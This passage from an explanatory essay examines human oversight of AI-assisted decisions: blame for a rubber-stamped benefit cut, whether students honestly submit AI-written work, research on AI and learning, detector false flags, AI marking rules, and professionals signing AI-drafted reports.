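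He also observes that people are involved in every machine decision, because somebody designs the system. The dispute is therefore about when a person should be involved. This framing is useful because a proper hearing after an automated decision may serve a claimant's interest in being heard better than a token approval before it.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That seems right when a judge decides how much mercy an offender deserves, since there may be no correct answer to measure errors against. It is less persuasive for adding up wages, and it hardly applies to decisions about things. In 2018, for example, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning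 tool that located defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right, set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, has failed on all counts, from accuracy to individual dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster people's agency. Human monitoring remains popular, though. Sele and Chugunova asked participants, who mostly liked technology, how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and the average answer was 75. Broad political support is one of the usual justifications for recognizing a new human right, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem (Shany, 2023), but it doesn't show that a safeguard works.

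The 40-second approval satisfies neither side of this debate, because it adds little accuracy and gives the woman none of the consideration that a human decision is supposed to provide. If an agency thinks it owes her a human decision, it should give the reviewer enough time to consider her case.

### What can the affected person know, refuse or contest?

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI system and neglecting the person whose life it affects. Ji's "illusion of opting" arises when people seem to have a meaningful choice but lose the ability to understand, question and change what is happening to them. The paper is a philosophical argument without new data, mostly about life choices such as careers. A similar illusion can arise when a decision is imposed, such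 as a benefit cut, because the claimant's right to challenge it can be illusory in much the same way.

The agency told the woman that an officer had reviewed her case, but she does not know that an AI system recommended the cut or that it counted her job twice. She can't refuse the automated assessment without giving up the benefit. She can appeal, but she has to guess what to appeal against, and if she does nothing, the agency may take her silence as acceptance. Green similarly objects that offering human review only on request puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to seek a review.

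The agency could do much better at little cost by sending her the two job records before the cut and continuing to pay her until she answered. She knows how many jobs she has, so she would have spotted the error at once. This would not help a claimant who cannot read the letter or is too ill to reply, so the agency would still need staff to contact people who do not respond.

Ji also argues that institutions should repair the opportunities that people lose through a bad AI-guided decision, not just reverse the decision. If the woman has lost her flat by the time she wins her appeal, back payments won't return it to her. She may need help finding another.

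### Dividing responsibility for the 40 seconds

How much blame each party deserves depends on facts that would not appear in the agency's letter. Suppose the manager expects each caseworker to finish 600 cases in seven hours, or one every 42 seconds. Suppose also that the agency bought the system to save on staff and never tested whether caseworkers catch its errors. Finally, suppose the provider knew the system sometimes counts a job twice when an employer changes its name, but mentioned this only deep in the manual.

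| Who | What they knew or could change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Could open the job records and reject the cut, but would then miss the target | Approving a cut he had not examined |
| Manager | Set the target and could see the approval times | Making careful review impossible while counting every case as reviewed |
| Agency (deployer) | Chose the system, the staffing and the wording of the letter | Cutting payments through a process it had never tested, and misleading the woman about it |
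| Provider | Knew about the fault and could have fixed it or shown a warning on the screen | Selling a system with a known fault and a warning few people would see |

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking, before blaming someone, whether their role demanded too much of them or conflicted with another duty. The caseworker's role did both. He could not compare tax records properly in 42 seconds, and he could not take longer without failing at his job as the manager had defined it. He still did something wrong if he knew that his approvals were not real checks and told nobody, but it was a small wrong compared with designing the job that way.

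The manager deserves more of the blame, unless the agency had already cut the staff so far that no other target was possible. In that case, most of the blame belongs to the agency's leaders, who had the most choice. The provider's share depends on what it told the leaders. If it explained the fault clearly and they went ahead anyway, they are mainly responsible. If it hid the fault, they are still to blame for not testing the system, but the provider's share of the blame is much larger.

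The caseworker would be the main person to blame for the missed error if he had had ten minutes, no target to meet and both job records in front of him, and had clicked "approve" to get to lunch. The provider would be no less to blame for the fault, because the caseworker's carelessness did not create it.

The design of the screen could matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. A low override rate like this does not prove that staff agree without thinking. But if the caseworker's screen worked the same way, it would not have required him to form his own view, and the people who designed or approved it would share responsibility for that.

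The agency took the woman's money, so it should repay her at once, without waiting to settle who was at fault. It should also search its records for other people whose jobs the system counted twice, because many of them will not have appealed.

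## Is it honest for a student to submit AI-generated work?

A student who submits an essay has a duty to the examiner, who uses it to judge what the student can do, whereas a caseworker who reviews a benefit cut owes care to the person it affects. An examiner who sets a question on the causes of the First World War wants evidence that the student can find sources, weigh them and build an argument. If an AI system did all of that, even an excellent essay is no evidence of the student's ability.

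Submitting AI-generated work is dishonest if it leads the examiner to believe something false about what the student did. Whether it does depends on the task and on what the student says about the work. If a lecturer asks for the best marketing plan students can produce with any tool they like, a student who hands in an AI draft doesn't deceive anyone.

### Four possible wrongs

Deception is only one possible objection to AI-generated coursework. A student may also take credit she hasn't earned, put her classmates at a disadvantage, or miss what she would have learned by doing the work. Some of these objections no longer apply when AI use is permitted, disclosed or universal, but others remain.

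| Possible wrong | If the rules permit AI | If the student discloses it | If everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the examiner | Gone, unless she lies about how she used it | Gone, if the disclosure is accurate | Remains until examiners know |
| Taking unearned credit | Remains if people read the mark as a sign of unaided ability | Gone if the examiner gives credit only for her part | Remains |
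| Disadvantaging classmates | Smaller, but some students have better tools | Gone if the examiner adjusts the mark | Mostly gone within the class |
| Losing the learning | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Unearned credit matters most outside the university. An employer who hires an accounting graduate assumes that she can do accounts, and has probably never seen her lecturers' AI policy. If the university's rules let her pass without learning any accounting, her degree misleads the employer even though she was honest, and the university is more to blame than she is.

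A student who misses out on learning by submitting AI-generated work mainly harms herself, so missing out is closer to imprudence than to dishonesty. It also concerns other people if she goes on to treat patients or design bridges.

Most students use AI to help with assessed work, but far fewer include text it wrote. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), published by HEPI, a British think tank on higher education, reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, compared with just over half two years earlier. The most common uses were explaining concepts (61%) and summarising articles (49%). A quarter had put AI text into their work after editing it, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% in 2024. Only 15% considered it acceptable to include AI text directly.

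Some students who avoided AI resented those who didn't. One complained, "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work." Permitting AI would not make the competition entirely equal either. Students from households with a manual or unemployed main earner were less likely than others to have used AI to generate text (51% compared with 59%). Free tools exist, and the survey does not explain the gap.

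### Does careful checking make the text the student's own?

Suppose a student checks every fact in an AI draft, corrects two errors and agrees with every sentence that remains. She has reviewed it well and can answer for its accuracy. But the examiner wanted to know whether she could construct the argument, and checking it doesn't show that. Nobody would call her the author of an essay she had bought from a ghostwriter and checked just as carefully.

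A spelling checker seems harmless by comparison because it usually doesn't do the work being tested. In a history essay, it corrects the student's spelling but leaves her argument unchanged. In a French dictation, it would do exactly what the examiner is assessing. A human proofreader who fixes the commas in a history essay is much like the spelling checker, but one who reorders the paragraphs and supplies a missing counterargument has done some of the history. How much of the tested work the help replaces matters much more than whether it comes from a person or a machine.

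A ghostwriter does nearly all of the named author's work, but ghostwriting isn't always dishonest. People who listen to a president's speech know that presidents employ speechwriters, and they don't treat the speech as a test of the president's prose. An examiner, however, uses an essay to test the student.

The hardest case is a student who checks and rewrites every line of an AI draft. She may look up each source and replace the main claim with a better one, and by the end she may know as much as classmates who began with a blank page. Or she may only rephrase each sentence, in which case the argument, the structure and the choice of evidence still come from the AI system. The number of lines she changed is therefore a poor measure of authorship, and a better one is how many of the decisions that earn marks she made herself.

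An examiner could test this by asking her why she rejected an obvious alternative explanation. A good answer would show that she understands the argument now, though not that she could have produced it without the draft.

A student who has made the essay her own in this sense is still dishonest if she claims to have written it without AI. A student who openly submits an unedited AI draft where the rules allow it is honest, though she may deserve a low mark.

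### Preparing for jobs that use AI

The best defence of AI-generated coursework is that students will soon work in offices where everyone uses AI. Employers who need a report quickly won't value a graduate's ability to write it unaided if that takes hours longer. Judging a draft also takes thought, because the student has to notice what is missing, question fluent sentences, check the sources and decide what to keep. On this view, universities should teach and mark that skill instead of unaided writing, which employers no longer need. Many students would agree, since 68% in the HEPI survey thought that using generative AI effectively was essential to thrive, but only 48% said their teachers were helping them develop AI skills for their careers.

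This is a good argument for setting some tasks in which students use AI, but it does not excuse using AI secretly in the others. A child who hides a calculator during a mental arithmetic test is cheating, even though engineers use calculators at work.

The defence also assumes that students can learn to judge drafts without first learning the subject. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Wharton business school professor Hamsa Bastani worries that people who use AI as a crutch will not build the basic skills they need to use it well. The experiments on reviewers support her concern, since people who knew less about the subject tended to catch fewer AI errors.

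Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students with AI support but no lecturer feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while students who received both had the highest scores. The account deserves limited weight because it includes no scores or sample size, but confident beginners are the kind of people who would approve a bad draft.

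Students need to learn a subject before they can judge a draft about it, but this doesn't mean they must write every essay unaided. Experiments are needed to show how much of that learning depends on doing the work themselves.

### What students learn when AI helps

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students in Turkish high-school mathematics classes worked on practice problems. Some could use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others could use GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

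During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. The form of the help therefore made a large difference to what students learned. Practice grades were a poor guide to learning, since GPT Tutor's gain in practice did not lead to a comparable gain in the exam. The exam took place in the same 90-minute session, so the experiment does not show what happens over a school year.

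A new trial of essay writing had a more favourable result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, blockchain or carbon capture and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, both unannounced and without AI.

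On the first test, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who answered 56.3% of questions correctly on average. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that smaller difference could more easily be due to chance. Some of the first gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group admitted more often to breaking the rules of the first test, and the gain falls by about half when those who admitted it are excluded. No student broke the rules in the second session.

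The chat logs suggest that how students used AI mattered here too. Of the students who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Graders rated the essays of students who delegated the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. Those who delegated had lost this advantage a week later, when they had to write unaided.

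This matches the worry about lost learning, but only about 70 students used the AI, so the 9% who delegated everything were about six people. They also chose to delegate, so they might have learned less even without the AI. The students who combined explanations with AI writing did best on the first test, so letting AI write part of an essay doesn't necessarily prevent learning. A July draft of the paper by Contractor and Reyes reported little change in essay quality, but the October version reports better essays in both sessions.

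Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish one. In four, students steered towards using AI as an aid to their own work did better on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference to what students learned. Across 14 earlier experiments that tested students without AI afterwards, access to AI tools raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect for education. But many of those tools had special features for teaching, and Williamson argues in *The problem with evidence production on AI in education* (2026) that poor comparisons and publication bias have inflated claims about AI's benefits for learning.

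### When students can finish early

Students in the Middlebury trial had a fixed period for learning and few distractions. Students working at home can use AI to finish sooner and do something else. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county, using up to 30 months of records. They compared how results changed after pupils started using AI with how results changed among pupils who never used it.

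After six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in closed-book monthly exams had fallen by 20%. The drop was concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework implausibly fast and seemed to be handing it over to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI scored about as well in the exams as those pupils.

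These pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI. Some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school, which would have lowered their exam scores anyway. Pupils also had to report afterwards when they had started using it. The estimated loss is very large by the standards of education research, so other studies need to confirm its size.

American college students also seem to be spending less time on work that AI can do. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

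When students answered under supervision, their response times did not shift in this way. But on supervised questions about material they had already studied, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance.

The 25% figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 6,698 answers and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The data do not show which students used AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, and FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

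A much smaller study of essay writers drew more public attention, but it is weaker evidence than the exam results. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote. According to a summary by Strömberg and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT had more trouble recalling their own arguments and showed weaker connectivity in their brain activity. Critics have objected to the small sample and to how the researchers analysed and reported the recordings. Only 18 people took part in the last session, when participants switched between writing with and without ChatGPT. Weaker connectivity is also not a measure of learning, since people who do less of the writing may show less of the brain activity that goes with it.

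### What can a university enforce?

Examiners had trouble recognising AI-written work even when the technology was new. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used fake student accounts to submit 63 answers written by GPT-4 to take-home exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. They did not edit the answers to hide where they came from. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions. On average, these submissions scored about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students, some of whom may have used AI themselves.

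GPT-4 is now an old model and markers have become more alert to AI, so the 94% figure can't be used to estimate how much AI work goes undetected today. But the test showed early on that a university could not rely on its markers to enforce a ban.

If students work at home, a ban on AI-generated work relies mostly on their honesty, because AI detectors can miss AI text and wrongly flag honest students' work. In the HEPI survey, only 21% of students said that their institution's ban or discouragement made them less likely to use AI, down from 31% a year earlier. A ban does make it clear that submitting an AI draft is dishonest, but it also puts students who obey it at a disadvantage to those who don't.

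Under graded permissions with disclosure, a lecturer might allow students to use AI for finding ideas but not for writing text, and ask them to state what they used. Honest students then know what is allowed and can still get help with a difficult concept. But the lecturer can only require students to hand in a statement, and has little way of knowing whether it is true.

The Middlebury trial suggests that such statements could be unreliable. According to the chat logs, 29% of the students allowed to use AI had it draft text, but only 17% reported this a week later. They had permission and no obvious reason to lie, so some may have forgotten or understood "drafting" differently. Students whose marks are at stake have more reason to leave out their use of AI, especially if they expect an examiner to think less of work that involved it.

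The University of Sydney divides assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, in which students may use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend a similar combination of AI-free assessments and ones in which students are expected to use AI. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of AI answers to university course questions, recommends that universities consider returning to in-person exams for assessments that mainly test factual knowledge. It also recommends that they assume students will use AI in unsupervised work.

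Supervision is the only one of these policies that lets a university control whether students use AI, and then only while they are in the room. Even with two proctors watching each lab in the Middlebury trial, some students broke the rules of the first test. Supervised exams also need rooms and staff, and they can be hard to attend for students with mental health conditions or family responsibilities, as Scarfe and colleagues acknowledge. A short exam also cannot show whether a student can pursue a question for weeks.

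### One essay under three policies

Suppose history students have two weeks to write 1,500 words on why Britain entered the First World War. The lecturer wants to know whether they can choose evidence, weigh several causes and defend a conclusion. One student has an AI system write the essay, then checks the quotations and rewords the sentences. Her classmate reads three books and writes the essay himself.

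| Policy | Is it honest to submit the AI-drafted essay? | What can the university enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | Very little, unless she leaves obvious traces or confesses |
| AI for ideas and feedback only, with a statement of use | Only if she admits that AI wrote the draft, which breaks the rules | That she hands in a statement |
| Any AI at home, then a supervised essay on a related question | Yes, if she makes no false claim about how she wrote it | That she writes the second essay without AI |

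Under the first two policies, the lecturer may give her a higher mark than her classmate without discovering what she did. Under the third, the supervised essay shows how much each of them can do alone. It also gives her a practical reason to use AI as a tutor for the first essay. In Contractor and Reyes's proposed model, students delegate more when they place less value on what they learn, and an exam on the same subject raises that value.

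The university can still lose this information by combining the marks badly. Suppose the pass mark in the exam room is 40, and she gets 75 for the essay at home and 35 in the exam room, while her classmate gets 60 and 70. If the home essay counts for 70% of the total, both get 63 overall. She passes comfortably, although she failed the only part that tested her own ability. The university should therefore require a pass in the supervised part or report the two marks separately.

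It could also replace the exam with a conversation in which the student explains her choice of sources and answers an objection. That would test her knowledge of the essay she submitted and depend less on how quickly she writes. Ten-minute conversations with 300 students would take 50 hours of an examiner's time.

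## What must a teacher check before acting on AI marks and detector flags?

Many universities run students' essays through an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Some teachers also have an AI system propose marks or draft feedback. The detector's flag and the proposed mark are both AI suggestions, and the teacher is the reviewer.

A teacher can check an AI mark by reading the essay, but a detector flag gives her much less to check. A plagiarism checker shows the copied source beside the student's sentence, whereas an AI detector gives only a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector cannot provide evidence that anyone could verify.

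### How a detector reaches its score

The detector GPTZero relies on "perplexity", or how surprising the word choices in a text are, and "burstiness", or how much that surprise varies. For example, "1914" is unsurprising after "The First World War began in". Language models tend to write predictably and evenly, so GPTZero treats such prose as a sign of AI. Two other detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. It is hard to say why a detector trained this way flagged a particular essay, and Pangram's founder has called his own detector a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

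Neither method uses any information about how the student worked. A score of 95% means the text strongly resembles AI writing, not that there is a 95% chance she cheated.

The university also has to decide how high a score must be to count as a flag. A higher threshold flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first set the highest rate of false flags it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare how much AI text each detector finds at that rate.

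### How accurate are detectors?

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag ordinary human writing. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews and novels, and none wrongly flagged more than 2.4% in any genre. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of such writing, and the passages came from well-known writers, not students.

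Detectors do worse on text that someone has disguised or polished. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite or replace 642 published research abstracts, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors.

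| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human, before ChatGPT (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% |
| AI, from a simple prompt (Epoch AI) | 100% | 99% |
| AI, imitating an author (Epoch AI) | 90% | 89% |
| Human abstract with AI-polished wording (Karr and colleagues) | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI-written or AI-polished abstract, then humanized (Karr and colleagues) | 2–3% | 4% |

An author who asked AI to improve her own prose was therefore far more likely to trigger a flag than one who humanized an AI draft. But the polishing went beyond correcting grammar, and the texts were published abstracts, not student essays. Humanizers also differ in how well they evade detection. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages rewritten by another humanizer, while GPTZero missed about half or more.

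The dispute about non-native writers began with Liang and colleagues in 2023. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates their finding that seven detectors misclassified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers but hardly any by American eighth-graders. This was probably because people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its tool showed a significant difference only on texts under 300 words.

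Newer work suggests that the problem varies by detector and by language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged almost none of them and another flagged all. When human editors improved the English, some detectors flagged more manuscripts and others fewer. The experiment included no commercial detectors, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English pattern.

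The test closest to student coursework used university application essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". The detectors also have a "mixed" label for texts they classify as partly AI-written. When the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and lowered the confidence threshold, GPTZero's false flags rose about tenfold. A teacher should therefore find out which label and threshold produced a flag before drawing conclusions from it.

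### How many flagged students are innocent?

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. A detector that flags 80% of the AI essays and 1% of the others would wrongly flag 90 essays. These rates are invented, but even a low rate of false flags can lead to many false accusations.

| | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false flags | 800 | 90 | 10% |
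| 4% false flags | 800 | 360 | 31% |
| 1% false flags, but only 100 AI essays | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 1% false flags, plus 400 of 1,000 honest students who used permitted AI polishing | 800 | 480 | 38% |

In the first row, about one flagged student in ten is innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays. If it wrongly flags 4%, about three in ten are innocent. The innocent share also rises when fewer students cheat, because honest students then write more of the essays. The last row uses an assumed flag rate of 40% for essays whose wording students have polished with AI, which is near the low end of what Karr and colleagues found.

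A university can't tell which row applies to it, because it doesn't know how many of its students submit AI essays. So it can't assume that a flag means a 90% chance of guilt, which it might consider enough to decide a case on the balance of probability. The average false-flag rate may also be wrong for a particular student. If a detector wrongly flags her writing style once, it will probably do so again, so a second flag adds little to the case against her. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether she used AI in a way the rules allowed.

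### What can settle a case?

A university in England or Wales accused a student with autism of including large sections of AI-generated text in an essay. The student denied it, described their planning and notes, and pointed out that the detector had flagged an earlier essay that the university had accepted as the student's own work. A panel gave the essay zero, and the university rejected an appeal.

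The student then complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a series of case summaries, the panel had looked at the essay as well as the detector's report. But it had not properly considered the planning material, and had compared the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work. The OIA upheld the complaint. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

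The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. The university should tell the student in writing what she may have done wrong and why it thinks so, and give her all the evidence, including the detector's report, before any meeting. The panel should ask for notes and drafts, consider whether language or disability could explain her style, and give reasons for its finding and its penalty.

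Drafts and version history show how the essay developed. If the argument changed over two weeks, with abandoned paragraphs and late corrections, that is good evidence that the student wrote it, though she could have copied out an AI draft bit by bit. It is suspicious when 1,500 words appear at once, but she may have written them in another program, so the teacher should ask her about it before drawing a conclusion.

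An oral examination can test whether she understands the essay and can explain how she wrote it. It should take place soon after she submits the work. In another OIA case, a university relied entirely on an oral examination that the student said came too late for them to remember the work well. The examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student did the assignment. The OIA upheld the complaint. Panels can also misreport what a student says. One panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had only described using Google to find synonyms.

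Invented references are stronger evidence than a detector score, because anyone can check whether a source exists. But a teacher still needs to consider the student's explanation for them. One postgraduate whose essay contained invented references said they were recording errors, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university had not explained why it found this unpersuasive, and offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

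A university can still punish misconduct under these safeguards. The OIA let a mark of zero stand for a student who admitted using AI for a dissertation without declaring it, after finding that the university had considered the notes, the oral examination and the student's response.

A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because it may make mistakes on the same kinds of prose as the first. In that case it could flag all 90 innocent students in the first row of the table, whereas it would flag only about one of them if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero both gave higher scores to texts with many long words and academic terms, so the detectors' mistakes are probably related. The two also disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*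 (2025), and when they disagree, a teacher can believe whichever one confirms her suspicion.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes these frequent users as accurate and robust detectors of AI text. But the markers in the University of Reading test missed nearly all the AI exam answers, and a teacher who feels certain that a text is AI-written may never have found out how often she is right. A student also can't respond to a teacher's impression as she can to a claim about her drafts.

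A lawsuit against the University of Michigan shows the danger, though no court has ruled on its claims. According to The Independent's *Michigan student accused of AI-generating papers sues for disability discrimination*, the student says her instructor found her style "unmistakable" and compared her essay with AI text generated from her own outline. Two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other, whoever wrote them. The complaint also quotes the instructor as posting, "I fear that grading has made me paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere."

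Mistakes can be expensive to correct. Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero after Turnitin gave a 100% likelihood that AI had written his essay. He said he had written it with help from the university's tutors. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a judge reversed the punishment and ordered the university to clear his record. His family spent more than $100,000 on the case, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*.

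Aformeziem (2026) reports in *Catching the wrong students* that some universities, including Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia, have stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. Universities that keep a detector should use a flag only as a reason to ask for drafts. They could also request drafts from a random sample of unflagged students.

### Can a teacher rely on an AI mark?

AI marks can look accurate on average and still be wrong about individual students. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave a set of physics essays an average of 66.3, while AI systems using the marking scheme gave 53.6. After the systems saw five marked examples, their average rose to 64.0, but their marks were bunched more tightly than the human ones. A system could produce this pattern by learning that most essays get a mark in the sixties,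 without learning to recognise a good essay. The human markers also agreed very little with one another, so agreement with any one of them was a weak test.

AI isn't always a harsher marker than the instructor. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a study of psychology essays in which AI graded more leniently than the instructors and its grades did not agree with theirs. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement between AI and human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a department can't rely on figures from elsewhere.

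The department could test its own system the way *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) did for physics exams. Four instructors marked every answer without seeing the AI's scores, and the researchers had the AI mark each answer several times to see whether its scores were stable. The department should then look at the largest disagreements, because an average can hide a few students whose marks are badly wrong.

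There is little direct evidence on whether teachers change AI marks they have already seen. In *AI-Educational Development Loop (AI-EDL)* (2025), a teacher gave significantly higher grades than the AI, but this doesn't show what the teacher would have given without the AI. Anchoring could pull a teacher's mark towards the AI's. She can guard against this by marking at least some essays, including a few from each grade band, before she looks at the AI's marks.

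### What exam regulators permit

Ofqual (2024), which regulates school exams and vocational qualifications in England but not university degrees, said that AI could not be the sole marker of a student's work. Its rules require human judgement in marking, and it was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, explains that an "assessor" must be a person and that the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking.

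Ofqual (2026) repeated this position in January, while describing AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers. On 16 July it replaced its 2024 policy, and in its summary of the new one it promises to "enable safe AI driven innovation" as well as to manage risks. Exam boards should check the July text before relying on the earlier statements.

A ban on AI as the sole marker doesn't by itself prevent teachers from rubber-stamping AI marks. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, has warned that appeals would be hard to run if AI were the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A student can now ask for a second human review, but if AI were the main marker, there would have been no proper first one.

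The eAA, an industry body for computer-based assessment, replies that human markers get tired and inconsistent too. It describes a system that sends answers to a person when the AI is less confident. As with any selective review, the exam board would first have to test how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes. Some answers would still get no human judgement. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also cover some AI marking.

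### Do teachers owe students the same disclosure?

A lecturer's duty to declare AI use has different grounds from a student's, even though a lecturer who demands that students declare it, then secretly uses it to write their feedback, seems to be applying a double standard. A student's essay is evidence of her ability, but nobody uses the feedback to assess the lecturer's knowledge, so accurate comments written with AI's help may serve the student just as well.

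The student still has reasons to want to know. She may assume that her teacher has read the essay and thought about it. Bauckham calls it a legitimate expectation that trained examiners mark exam work. She may also want to challenge a comment, and it helps to know whether it is her teacher's considered opinion or an AI suggestion he let through. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers said that students questioned whether AI evaluations were fair and fitted their work, and that they expected the teacher to confirm, revise or explain them.

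How much a teacher should disclose depends on what the AI did. He needn't mention a spelling checker. If AI drafts his comments, a note at the start of the course may be enough, provided he reads each essay and corrects the draft. If AI proposed the mark, he should say so beside the mark and explain how students can ask for a new one from someone who hasn't seen the first. Before uploading essays to a detector or another outside service, he should check that privacy law allows it and tell students.

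## What does a professional vouch for in signing an AI-drafted report?

Someone who signs a professional report usually tells the reader that its content is true, that the work it describes took place, and that a qualified person exercised judgement. Clients, courts and patients often act on a signed report without being able to check it, so they depend on all three assurances.

Suppose a structural engineer examines a cracked house for a buyer, and an AI system turns her notes into a report. The report correctly attributes the cracks to clay soil that shrinks in dry summers. If it also lists an inspection of the roof space that she never made, she misleads the buyer about her work by signing it. If she inspected everything but signed the diagnosis without considering a leaking drain, which can cause similar cracks, no qualified person has judged what caused them. The buyer loses nothing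 this time because the diagnosis is correct. But he paid for someone to rule out the drain, and he might have received the same report if it had been leaking.

### Invented cases in court

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases together. In one, a homeless man wanted a London council to house him temporarily. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five court decisions that did not exist. The reference number she gave for one belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute only allows it to.

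The council's solicitor looked for the five decisions and could not find them. The law centre that had hired the barrister dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" in a reply she had drafted. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The High Court thought she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it, but did not decide which.

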